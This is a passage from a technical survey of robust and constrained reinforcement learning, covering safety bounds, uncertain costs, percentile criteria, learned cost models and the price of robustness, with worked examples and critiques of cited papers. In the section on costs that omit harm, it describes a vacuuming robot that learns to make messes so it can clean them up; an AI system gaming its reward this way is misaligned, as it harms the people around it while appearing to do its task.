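A controller that follows its commands quickly has small α and β, which improves the bound. A policy that changes its commands often makes D larger and the bound worse. The proof sums the differences between the simplified and full models over all steps. Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a smaller δ to compensate for the loss.

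The loss can easily be too large to compensate for. Suppose a drone starts level and the policy asks for a forward tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), then an equal backward tilt to brake, then a level position. Then e₀ = 0.1 and D = 0.3. With α = β = 0.5 and random speed disturbances of 0.1 m/s per step, L is about 2 for the drone in the paper. The loss is therefore 2 × (0.1 + 0.15)/0.5 = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is loose because it counts every deviation from the simplified model as a possible failure, even if the drone is far from the edge of the safe region.

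Less random disturbance makes the bound worse, because the same tilt error then changes the distribution of the next state more. Without any disturbance, even the smallest tilt error leads to a different next state with certainty, so no finite L exists. The equations printed for the simulated drone contain no disturbance, so the theorem does not cover the paper's experiment.

The training also enforced a weaker limit than the one in the theorem. The theorem requires the expected total number of unsafe steps to be at most δ = 0.025, but the update printed in the paper compares δ with the average per step. In a flight of 200 steps, that would allow a discounted total of five unsafe steps.

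The experiment still supports the link between tracking and safety. The drone had to reach a target on the boundary of the safe region, so any overshoot was a violation. Rabiei and colleagues tested controllers with different speeds and damping from 100 starting states each. The drone left the safe region only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. The other controllers had no failures in 100 flights each, so their failure probabilities could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

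## Uncertain rewards and costs

The sim-to-real methods of the last section assume that the designer knows the cost of each step but not exactly how the robot moves. In many tasks, the designer knows the dynamics but is uncertain about the costs. A warehouse operator may know precisely how a robot travels along its rails but have only a rough estimate of the wear from each hard stop. A language model developer knows that a chosen sentence will appear in the reply, but has to learn from people's judgements how harmful the sentence is.

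If only the rewards and costs are uncertain, an ordinary worst-case constraint does not cause the duality gap or NP-hardness of RCMDPs. Zero-mean noise in single measurements is also harmless, because the limit applies to an expected total, which such noise does not change. The designer has to guard against errors in the average cost of a state and action, because these recur at every visit.

### Why known dynamics make the problem convex

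With known dynamics, the expected cost is the sum of c(s, a) x(s, a) over all states and actions, where x(s, a) is the policy's discounted visit frequency. As in an ordinary CMDP, the possible visit frequencies form a convex set. They satisfy linear equations, since the visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) recall in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* that every nonnegative solution of these equations belongs to some stationary policy.

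If the true cost table may be any member of a set 𝒞, the worst-case cost is

max over c in 𝒞 of Σ c(s, a) x(s, a).

For each fixed c, the sum is linear in x, so the worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. If a policy's visits are the average of two other policies' visits, its worst-case cost is at most the average of theirs, so the values of x within the limit form a convex set. The worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. Maximizing it over this set is a convex problem, and there is no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within every limit. The argument fails when transitions are uncertain because x then changes with the kernel, as it did for the machine that needs servicing.

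The set 𝒞 doesn't have to be rectangular or convex for this argument. Convexity isn't needed because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over all weighted averages of its members, though a convex set makes the maximum easier to compute. The policy must be allowed to randomize. Deterministic policies occupy only the corners of the set of visit tables, so a designer who insists on one has to search among those corners.

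### How large the safety margin is

Suppose a policy makes 3 discounted visits to one state and 4 to another. If each cost estimate may be wrong by 0.1, independently of the other, the worst case raises both, which increases the total cost by 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7. The designer has to keep the estimated total cost at least 0.7 below the limit.

If the two errors share a Euclidean budget of 0.1, their squares may add up to at most 0.01. The worst errors are then 0.06 and 0.08, in proportion to the visits, and the margin is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. In general, the margin is the budget times the square root of the sum of squared visits. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, prove a similar rule for rewards whose probability distribution is uncertain within a Wasserstein radius. The worst-case return is the nominal return minus that radius times a norm of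 the visits. The norm depends on how the designer measures distance between rewards.

The margin is smaller because the assumption is stronger. A shared budget of 0.1 rules out the case in which both costs are 0.1 too low. Raising the budget to 0.141, which is large enough to include that case, brings the margin back to 0.707.

The two sets also lead to different behaviour. All policies make the same total number of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), which is 7 here. If every cost has the same independent error bound, the margin is 0.7 for every policy, so the designer can lower the limit by 0.7 and solve an ordinary CMDP. With a shared budget, the margin depends on how the policy spreads its visits. Seven visits to a single state need a margin of 0.7, while 3.5 visits to each of two states need 0.49. The robust policy may therefore divide its time between two equally good routes to avoid relying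 on one cost estimate.

### The percentile criterion

Worst-case sets treat all their members alike, but a designer who has data often knows that some errors are less likely than others. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, use such probabilities directly. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest return y that the true model delivers with probability at least 1 − ε:

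maximize y, subject to: the probability that the return is at least y is 1 − ε or more.

The probability concerns the designer's uncertainty about the model, not the luck of a single run.

For uncertain rewards that follow a Gaussian distribution, the return of a fixed policy is Gaussian too, because it is a weighted sum of the rewards. The problem becomes

maximize the mean return − z × √(xᵀΣx),

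where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the rewards and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that commercial software solves efficiently. For a cost limit, the designer adds the same term to the estimated cost.

In the example with 3 and 4 visits, if each cost estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.5. If both errors come from a single mistake, such as a badly calibrated sensor, the total's standard deviation is 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues also treat the case where the designer knows the means and covariances but not the shape of the distribution. The problem remains a second-order cone program, with z replaced by √((1 − ε)/ε).

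| What the designer assumes | Margin at 95% | Margin at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent errors | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Gaussian, one shared error | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| Independent errors, shape unknown | 2.18 | 4.97 |

At 99% confidence, dropping the Gaussian assumption makes the margin more than four times as large. Safety limits usually require high confidence, where the assumed shape of the distribution matters most and the data provide the least evidence about it.

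The percentile criterion is less demanding than requiring the uncertainty set to contain the true costs with 95% probability. For two independent errors, the ellipse that produces the margin of 0.82 contains the true costs with 74% probability. This is enough because the policy still satisfies its constraint under many of the costs outside the ellipse. An ellipse with 95% coverage would give a margin of 1.22. The margin of 0.82 is valid if the Gaussian describes the designer's beliefs after seeing the data. If the 95% instead refers to how often the procedure works over repeated data sets, the designer needs the margin of 1.22, because the choice of policy depends on the same data as the estimates.

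*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, an earlier paper by Delage and Mannor, considers paying for better estimates. In the example, the money should go to the state with 4 visits, because halving the error there reduces the standard deviation of the total from 0.5 to 0.36, while halving it in the other state reduces it only to 0.43.

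### Where the percentile becomes hard

The criterion loses its convenient form when the transitions are uncertain, because the return then depends on products of transition probabilities over many steps and is no longer a weighted sum of the uncertain quantities. Nguyen and colleagues describe the case in which the transition probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, the usual way to express beliefs about probabilities after counting outcomes. The problem is then intractable, so designers have to use approximations.

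Problems with uncertain rewards can also be computationally hard. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the percentile problem as NP-hard, and *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes the version with uncertain rewards the same way, both citing Delage and Mannor. The Gaussian result is an exception. The convexity argument above doesn't apply to percentiles, because it concerns the worst case over a fixed set.

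Suppose a policy must keep its expected cost within a limit of 1 with 95% probability, and 20 cost tables are equally likely. Route A costs 10 under the first table and nothing under the others, and route B costs 10 under the second table and nothing under the others. Each route meets the limit with 95% probability, so both are acceptable. A policy that takes each route half the time has an expected cost of 5 under both the first and the second table, so it meets the limit with a probability of only 90%. The acceptable policies therefore don't form a convex set, because averaging two of them can produce an unacceptable one. The designer in effect has to decide which tables to ignore. With 1,000 sampled tables and 95% confidence, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 50 that the policy may fail.

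The percentile also ignores how bad the excluded cases are. Route A would still pass if it cost 10,000 under the first table. Averaging the worst cases, as RAMU did for sampled models, takes their size into account and restores convexity. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless prefer the percentile when data are scarce. In a one-step test with 1,000 reward samples per action, a decision maker who compared estimated percentiles picked the better of two actions more often than one who compared tail averages, especially when extreme values were common. Extreme values make the tail average hard to estimate because it includes them, but they are also the reason a safety limit needs a margin.

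### Learning the reward from a demonstration

Brown and colleagues use tail averages in a setting where nobody writes down the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward from an expert's behaviour, and many rewards usually fit the same demonstration. Their method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), draws a large number of plausible rewards from the posterior distribution, the probabilities that remain after the agent has seen the demonstration. It then maximizes

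λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst few per cent of rewards).

λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, not a Lagrange multiplier. At 1 the agent ignores risk, and at 0 it considers only the tail. Because the return is linear in the visits, the problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues report solving it with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Sampling the rewards is harder for complex tasks, because the usual method solves an MDP repeatedly.

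The first test used a prior distribution over costs and no demonstration. A machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high cost, and that chance grows with age. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%, or 20 samples. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved returns in the tail while reducing the average return only slightly.

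In the second test, the agent had to cross a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The single demonstration used only white cells, and its starting point left the best route from the top right corner unclear. Brown and colleagues again drew 2,000 rewards, took the worst 5% as the tail and compared two versions of BROIL, one that measures the return itself and one that subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward.

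With λ = 0, the version that measures return relative to the demonstrator's avoided all red cells. The version that measures plain return took a shortcut through one red cell, because in many of its worst cases white cells also carried high penalties, and a longer path over them reduced the return more. Both paths are sensible given their objectives, but if red means lava, only the first is safe. The designer's choice between these objectives is separate from the choice of how cautious to be.

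BROIL had better tail performance than a risk-neutral method and a purely worst-case method, both of which chose their actions largely at random. Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on rewards from the same posterior that BROIL had optimized against. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimizes its criterion well, but it does not test whether the posterior contained the true reward. BROIL also puts a weight on bad outcomes instead of a limit on cost, and Brown and colleagues state that it "does not guarantee safety".

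The designer could add a constraint that keeps the average of the worst 5% of sampled costs below a threshold b, and the problem would remain a linear program.

### Cost models trained on people's judgements

When a language model answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action. No uncertain transition follows, and the expected cost is the probability-weighted sum of the possible replies' costs. The convexity argument applies if the policy can choose any distribution over replies, which a neural network can only approximate. In a longer conversation, the user's answers are part of the dynamics, so the transitions are uncertain again.

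The costs come from a learned model. In their review of related work, Ma and colleagues mention Bayesian ensembles of reward models and tail averages as ways to handle noisy rewards learned from human preferences. A linear model shows most clearly what a confidence bound on a learned model covers. In a linear model, the cost is a weighted sum of features, and people's labels determine the weights.

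Suppose one feature marks insults and another marks dangerous medical advice. After 100 labelled examples of the first and one of the second, the estimated weights have standard errors of 0.1 and 1 respectively. A policy with average feature counts of 3 and 4 then needs a margin of 6.6 at 95% confidence, while one with counts of 7 and 0 needs only 1.15. The bound steers the policy towards behaviour that people have labelled often, just as SPiDR steered the race car towards movements for which its simulators gave similar predictions.

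Such a bound covers the error from having a limited number of labels, provided that the features are right and the labellers' mistakes are random, but not a mistake that all the labellers share. An ensemble of neural networks has the same weakness, since networks trained on the same labels can all produce the same wrong answer.

Optimization makes the bound even less reliable. Suppose 100 replies all have a true cost of 1 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest estimate will be around 0.25, and a policy that looks for low-cost replies will pick that one. Adding a margin of 0.49 to the estimate gives 95% confidence for a reply chosen in advance, but covering all 100 replies at once, and hence whichever one the policy picks, requires a margin of about 0.99. A language model chooses among vastly more replies, so a successful test on randomly chosen replies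 is little evidence that the bound holds for those that training will favour.

Learning from comparisons causes a separate problem for a cost limit. People often find it easier to say which of two replies is more harmful than to score one reply, and the standard model for such data gives the probability of choosing A as

1 / (1 + e^−(cost of A − cost of B)).

People choose A 73% of the time whether the costs of replies A and B are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. Comparisons show the difference in cost but not whether either reply is below a threshold, however many people take part. If people only compare replies to the same prompt, the costs for each prompt include a separate unknown constant. The designer also needs absolute judgements, such as whether a given reply is acceptable, and the confidence bound on the limit depends on how many there are.

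### Separate budgets for transitions and rewards

Often neither the dynamics nor the rewards are certain. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, give each its own budget. Their algorithm adapts Monte-Carlo tree search, which plans from the current state by simulating many possible futures and extending the most promising ones. At each node it computes

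value of an action = worst-case reward + γ × worst-case value of the next state.

The two minimizations are separate because the uncertainty set lets rewards and transitions vary independently. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. It then leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the action's nominal value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9. If each budget allows 0.1 of the probability to move to the worse outcome, the worst-case value is 0.7 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.9. Of this loss of 1, 0.1 comes from the reward budget and 0.9 from the transition budget.

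Dam and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. The estimate converges to a value that is worst-case only within the tree, because at the maximum depth the algorithm substitutes the average result of a simple policy. With γ = 0.99 and a tree 20 steps deep, that average still has a weight of 0.82 in the root value.

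The experiments don't test the reward budget, since the researchers varied only the transitions. The researchers present a third task, deciding when to exercise a stock option, as a test of "reward robustness", but the uncertain quantity is the probability that the price rises. The clearest figures come from a task in which the agent crosses a frozen lake and sometimes slips. The table gives success rates in per cent for agents that planned with a slip probability of 0.3. The chi-squared set limits the squared relative changes in the probabilities.

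| Planner | Actual slip 0.1 | Actual slip 0.3 | Actual slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Total-variation set | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Chi-squared set | 55 | 35 | 18 |
| Wasserstein set | 58 | 32 | 20 |

In the middle column, the ordinary planner lost to a robust one by a factor of three even though the planning model was correct. An ordinary planner that had fully solved the correct model could hardly have lost at all, so the search evidently did not find a good plan in the simulations it was allowed. Some of the robust planners' lead in the other columns probably has the same cause, rather than better protection against a wrong model.

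Separate budgets can't represent a link between errors in costs and errors in transitions. On an icy day, for example, a delivery robot skids more often, and each skid may also do more damage. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) instead applies the percentile criterion to a finite list of scenarios, each of which can specify costs and transitions together. The resulting mixed-integer programs are hard to solve, so the paper also offers heuristics. Links among transitions raise similar difficulties.

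None of these joint methods has a separate safety constraint. Adding one could bring back the duality gap.

### A cost that leaves out the harm

All the margins in this section allow for errors in a cost estimate, but they don't help if the cost signal omits the harm altogether. Brown and colleagues mention a vacuuming robot that learns that picking up dirt is good and then makes messes in order to clean them up. If no feature of the cost model records who made the mess, every sampled cost function assigns this robot the same cost as a robot that cleans only messes it didn't make. The samples don't vary on this harm, so the margin for it is zero. More labels for the existing features only make the designer more confident in the wrong cost.

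Widening the uncertainty set to cover any harm the designer might have forgotten does not help either. Suppose an omitted harm could add up to 5 to the cost of any step. The designer does not know which steps are affected and so has to allow for 5 at every step. With 7 discounted visits, the margin is 35 for every policy. A limit below 35 rules out every policy, even a harmless one. If the limit is above 35, the margin is still the same for the honest cleaner and the mess-maker.

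Training can make the omission worse, because it reinforces harmful shortcuts that earn reward at no recorded cost. The optimization can't correct this itself, so someone has to notice the harm, for instance by watching the robot at work or reading complaints from the people around it, and add it to the cost. Until then, there is no estimate of the harm to which a safety margin could be applied.

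## What worst-case safety costs in return

A safety margin excludes some policies that would be safe in the real world, and the best of these may earn more than any policy that remains. The price of robustness measures this loss in the nominal model. It is the best nominal return when the constraint must hold only in that model, minus the nominal return of the policy chosen to satisfy the constraint in every model in the uncertainty set.

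### The price for the machine that needs servicing

In the two-state example, a request for service fails with probability p, and the machine must receive at least 0.1 discounted services. If the designer knows that p is 0.5, the machine can request service with probability 0.21 and earn a return of 1.900. If p were 0.75 instead, the same policy would provide only 0.051 discounted services, about half the requirement.

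A designer who allows for any p from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the machine request service twice as often. It then gets its 0.1 services even at p = 0.75. At p = 0.5 its return is 1.810, so robustness lowers the return by 0.09, or about 5%. These figures follow from the formulas of Ma and colleagues, who don't calculate this loss themselves.

| Highest p the designer allows for | Probability of asking | Return at p = 0.5 | Price |
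|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.900 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 1.877 | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.839 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.767 | 7.0% |
| 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.614 | 15.1% |
| Above 0.895 | – | No safe policy | – |

The loss in return grows slowly at first and then steeply. Above about 0.895, even a machine that always asks can't guarantee the limit of 0.1 services. A multiplier method may not make this obvious, because the multiplier keeps rising until the machine always asks. At p = 0.5 that machine earns 1.600, 16% less than the ordinary policy, and still has no guarantee. More training can't help, so the designer has to relax the limit, justify a smaller uncertainty set or build a more reliable machine.

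### Where excess caution comes from

An uncertainty set can be too large because its radius is hard to interpret. If an accident has a nominal probability of 10%, its worst-case probability is about 14% at a KL radius of 0.01, 26% at 0.1, 69% at 1 and 100% at 2.3. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. Once the radius reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model, the agent has to plan for the worst path the model allows, however unlikely.

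Rectangularity adds further caution because it lets every state be at its worst at once. Suppose a delivery robot crosses ten sections of floor. It skids with probability 0.05 on a dry section and 0.2 on a wet one, and the limit is one expected skid per trip. If all the sections are dry, the expected number of skids is 0.5. A rectangular set also includes the model in which all ten are wet, where the expected number is 2, so the constraint rules out the route. This is the right decision if all the sections can be wet together, but far too cautious if they rarely are.

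The worst cases for return and safety may also come from different models. The robust machine's worst-case return is 1.727, at p = 0.25, and its worst-case service is 0.1, at p = 0.75. Return and service add up to 2 for any single p, but these worst-case values add up to 1.827, so no machine could have both. The guarantee therefore looks worse than any possible outcome, but the policy doesn't change, because it requests service as rarely as the constraint permits either way.

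In other problems, the worst-case return changes which policy is chosen. If one safe policy has a return of 10 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case, and another safe policy has a return of 7 in every model, maximizing the worst-case return selects the second and lowers the nominal return by 3. This loss comes from protecting the return, not from the safety requirement. A designer who needs only the safety guarantee can avoid it by measuring the return in the nominal model, as in the weaker problem that Mankowitz and colleagues studied.

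### Limiting how many states can go wrong

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed an uncertainty set that limits how many states may deviate from the nominal model. The parameters of each deviating state may still take any value in their range. If at most two sections of the robot's floor can be wet, the expected number of skids is at most 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the robot may take the route.

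The problem's difficulty depends on when the adversary chooses. In the non-adaptive version, the adversary fixes the deviating states in advance. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), this version is NP-hard in general but tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. In the adaptive version, the adversary chooses during the run. Grand-Clément notes that this version is equivalent to a game in which both sides see everything that has happened. If we add the number of remaining deviations to the state, we can solve the game step by step, even when both rewards and transitions are uncertain.

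The same idea underlies k-rectangular sets, which Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced in 2016. In these sets, the adversary's choices in some states can restrict its choices in the others, but in at most k different ways. If the adversary is limited to two deviations, for example, k is three, because it may have two, one or none left.

Other non-rectangular sets may exclude many implausible models without making the worst case any milder. Grand-Clément points out that several classes of these sets give the same values for a policy as the rectangular sets built from them, and suggests using rectangular sets directly.

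The cap gives up protection against failures that share a cause. If each section of floor is independently wet 5% of the time, more than two are wet on only about 1% of trips. But if rain blows in through an open door, all ten may be wet together, and the robot exceeds its limit by a factor of two. The designer therefore needs evidence that failures are independent, which is often harder to get than a range for each one. A safety limit would also bring back the conflict between worst cases, since the adversary could choose different places for its two deviations when lowering the return than when raising the cost.

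### Sizing the set from data

Data can justify a smaller set. Suppose an engineer tests n requests for service and half of them fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by more than

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at most δ. The table uses δ = 0.05 and again assumes that p is really 0.5.

| Test requests | Radius | Upper limit on p | Return at p = 0.5 | Price |
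|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.433 | 0.933 | No safe policy | – |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.887 | 1.622 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.622 | 1.870 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.539 | 1.892 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.512 | 1.898 | 0.1% |

The first hundred tests recover most of the return lost to worst-case safety. After that, halving the radius of the uncertainty set takes four times as many tests and recovers very little more. Larger problems need more tests because the bound has to hold for every state and action at once.

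This radius covers sampling error in the system that produced the data. A million simulator tests would give a very precise estimate of the simulator's failure rate, but the real machine's rate could still differ. The designer needs a separate allowance for that difference, and only data from the real machine can reduce the allowance.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues study how many samples an agent needs once someone has chosen that allowance. For a KL radius below both (1 − γ)² and the smallest nominal probability, the agent needs a number of samples of the same order as in ordinary reinforcement learning. But at γ = 0.99 the radius must be below 0.0001, which lets a 10% accident risk rise only to 10.4%. For larger radii, their upper bound on the number of samples grows, so robustness can require more data as well as reduce return.

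With continuous states, there is no table of counts from which to calculate a radius. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead train several neural networks on the same recorded data and treat their predictions as the uncertainty set. These predictions are similar where data are plentiful, so the worst case is close to the nominal one, but they diverge where data are thin, which makes the agent cautious there.

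Tests of the method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, measured return without a safety constraint. A score of 100 represents expert performance. On mediocre data from Hopper, a one-legged robot, the method scored 109.4, while an older method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions scored 61.9. On expert data from HalfCheetah, it scored 90.7, below the older method's 97.3 and the best result of 107.2.

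This approach loses the confidence level because all of the networks could be wrong. It also keeps some of the caution it was meant to avoid. Lin and colleagues criticize rectangular sets for allowing independent worst cases at every state and action, but their algorithm allows them too, because it picks the worst network separately for each transition.

### Enlarging the set during training

An agent that faces a large uncertainty set from the start may never learn the task. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, let the KL radius grow as the agent improves. After each round, the algorithm sets

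new radius = old radius − step × [ γβ/(1 − γ) + 2α(old radius − target) ].

Here β measures how much worst-case value the agent loses at each step for a small increase in the radius. The first term in the brackets keeps the radius small while β is large, and the second, whose strength α the designer chooses, moves the radius towards the target.

They compared this schedule with ordinary training and with a fixed radius of 1. In the tests below, they randomly varied the simulator's physical parameters by up to 10% or 50%. DDPG is another standard algorithm for continuous control. The figures are average returns over five training runs.

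| Algorithm and robot | Ordinary, 10% | Fixed radius, 10% | Self-paced, 10% | Ordinary, 50% | Fixed radius, 50% | Self-paced, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| PPO, Hopper | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 675 | 815 | 993 | 353 | 415 | 555 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | 8,130 | 8,067 | 8,666 | 2,192 | 2,193 | 2,642 |
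| SAC, Walker2d | 4,130 | 4,001 | 5,212 | 849 | 805 | 1,662 |

With PPO on Walker2d, the fixed radius reduced the return by 71% at the mildest disturbance and brought no benefit at the strongest. With SAC it made little difference, and with DDPG on Hopper it helped. The self-paced schedule beat ordinary training in every row, though many of the confidence intervals overlap. Growing the radius on a fixed timetable was less reliable: it gave the best result with SAC on HalfCheetah at 10%, but did worse than ordinary training with PPO on the same robot.

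The schedule may get some of this return by stopping before the radius reaches its target. The two terms in the update cancel when the radius is still γβ/(2α(1 − γ)) short of the target. With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and β = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.495, about half of a target of 1. That may be acceptable when the goal is return, but a safety guarantee at radius 0.5 does not cover models at radius 1. A designer who used such a schedule with a constraint would have to check the final policy over the full uncertainty set. Satheesh and colleagues' experiments had no constraint.

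### When robust training earns more

Satheesh and colleagues also report that their agent often earned more reward than the ordinary one during training, without any disturbance. DRAC likewise earned more than two non-robust safe agents when no adversary was present. If training solved both problems exactly, a robust agent could not earn more than an ordinary one in the nominal model. The uncertainty set includes that model, so any policy that is safe over the set is also safe there, and the best ordinary policy earns at least as much as the best robust one. If a robust agent earns more, ordinary training has failed to find the best policy.

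Regularization could explain why robust training gets closer to it. A regularizer is a penalty that discourages extreme solutions, often to prevent overfitting. Derman, Geist and Mannor proved in 2021 that some robust MDPs are equivalent to regularized ones. Suppose the vector of reward errors for the actions in a state has a Euclidean norm of at most 1. The worst case then lowers the expected reward by the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This loss is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so robustness favours varied behaviour, much as SAC's objective does. When the transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the size of the value function.

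One of the evaluation routines that Ma and colleagues describe accounts for the worst case by subtracting a regularization penalty from the ordinary update for a linear value function. The penalty is γ times the radius times the norm of the function's weights. Regularization can also speed up training. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda prove that with exact values the error shrinks like 1/T after T rounds, but exponentially if the objective includes an entropy term that rewards varied actions. An agent with limited training time could therefore achieve a higher return with a regularized objective, even though the exact solution of that objective has a lower return.

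The equivalence doesn't establish that this happened in the experiments. Satheesh and colleagues argue that worst-case transitions add variety and keep the policy from overfitting to the deterministic simulator. But their agent collects its data in that simulator, and a KL set around a deterministic transition contains no other transition, so the exact worst case is the nominal value. If the algorithm estimates the worst case from the one recorded next state, it gets the nominal value minus γβ times the radius. A neural network outputs β, and training should reduce it to zero. Until then, the algorithm subtracts a small penalty at every step, which may well regularize training without varying the transitions.

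Such a penalty makes survival less rewarding, so it should do the most harm in tasks that end when the robot falls. The fixed radius hurt PPO on Walker2d and Hopper but not on HalfCheetah, which never ends early. These results fit the prediction, but the DDPG results on Hopper do not.

Weak baselines are another possible explanation. After the same million training steps, ordinary PPO earned 1,468 on HalfCheetah at the 10% disturbance, while ordinary SAC earned 8,130. PPO was far from the best possible policy, so almost any change that helped it learn could have raised its return. The self-paced schedule improved PPO's result by 59% and SAC's by only 7%. But on Walker2d it improved both by about a quarter, so weak baselines don't explain everything. A fairer test would give the ordinary agent an equally well-tuned regularizer and compare both agents on a small problem with a known optimum.

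Making only the return robust barely reduced the overshoot in Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments, so a higher return is not evidence of greater safety.

### Measuring return and violations together

To measure how much return is lost to safety, researchers have to vary the level of robustness and report return and violations at each level. When Queeney and colleagues' adversary controlled 10% of the actions in training instead of 5%, the share of safe tests rose by six percentage points, but the return fell by about a tenth. Two levels are too few to show whether the loss grows steeply with more robustness, as it does for the machine.

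A shared benchmark would make such comparisons easier. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often test robust agents in one-off environments that may favour their own algorithm. Their benchmark offers more than 60 tasks in which a designer can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or once per episode. One option changes a robot's torso length from 0.3 to 0.5, and another uses a language model to choose the disturbance.

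Nine of the tasks, called Safety MuJoCo, have constraints such as a speed limit or a requirement not to fall. They can test whether a safe agent still meets its constraint when conditions change. But the benchmark's general objective is to maximize return under disturbance, with no cost threshold and no requirement that a limit hold over a specified set of models. Passing its tests therefore doesn't establish worst-case safety. Ma and colleagues decided that Safety MuJoCo needed too much adaptation for their problem and added their own energy limit to the benchmark's HalfCheetah task.

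A worst-case guarantee also covers only some types of disturbance. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is equivalent to changing the transition kernel, so a suitable uncertainty set can cover it. A faulty sensor, however, makes the agent act on the wrong state. An agent whose policy is safe under every kernel in the set can still drive into a wall if its sensor places the wall a metre too far away.
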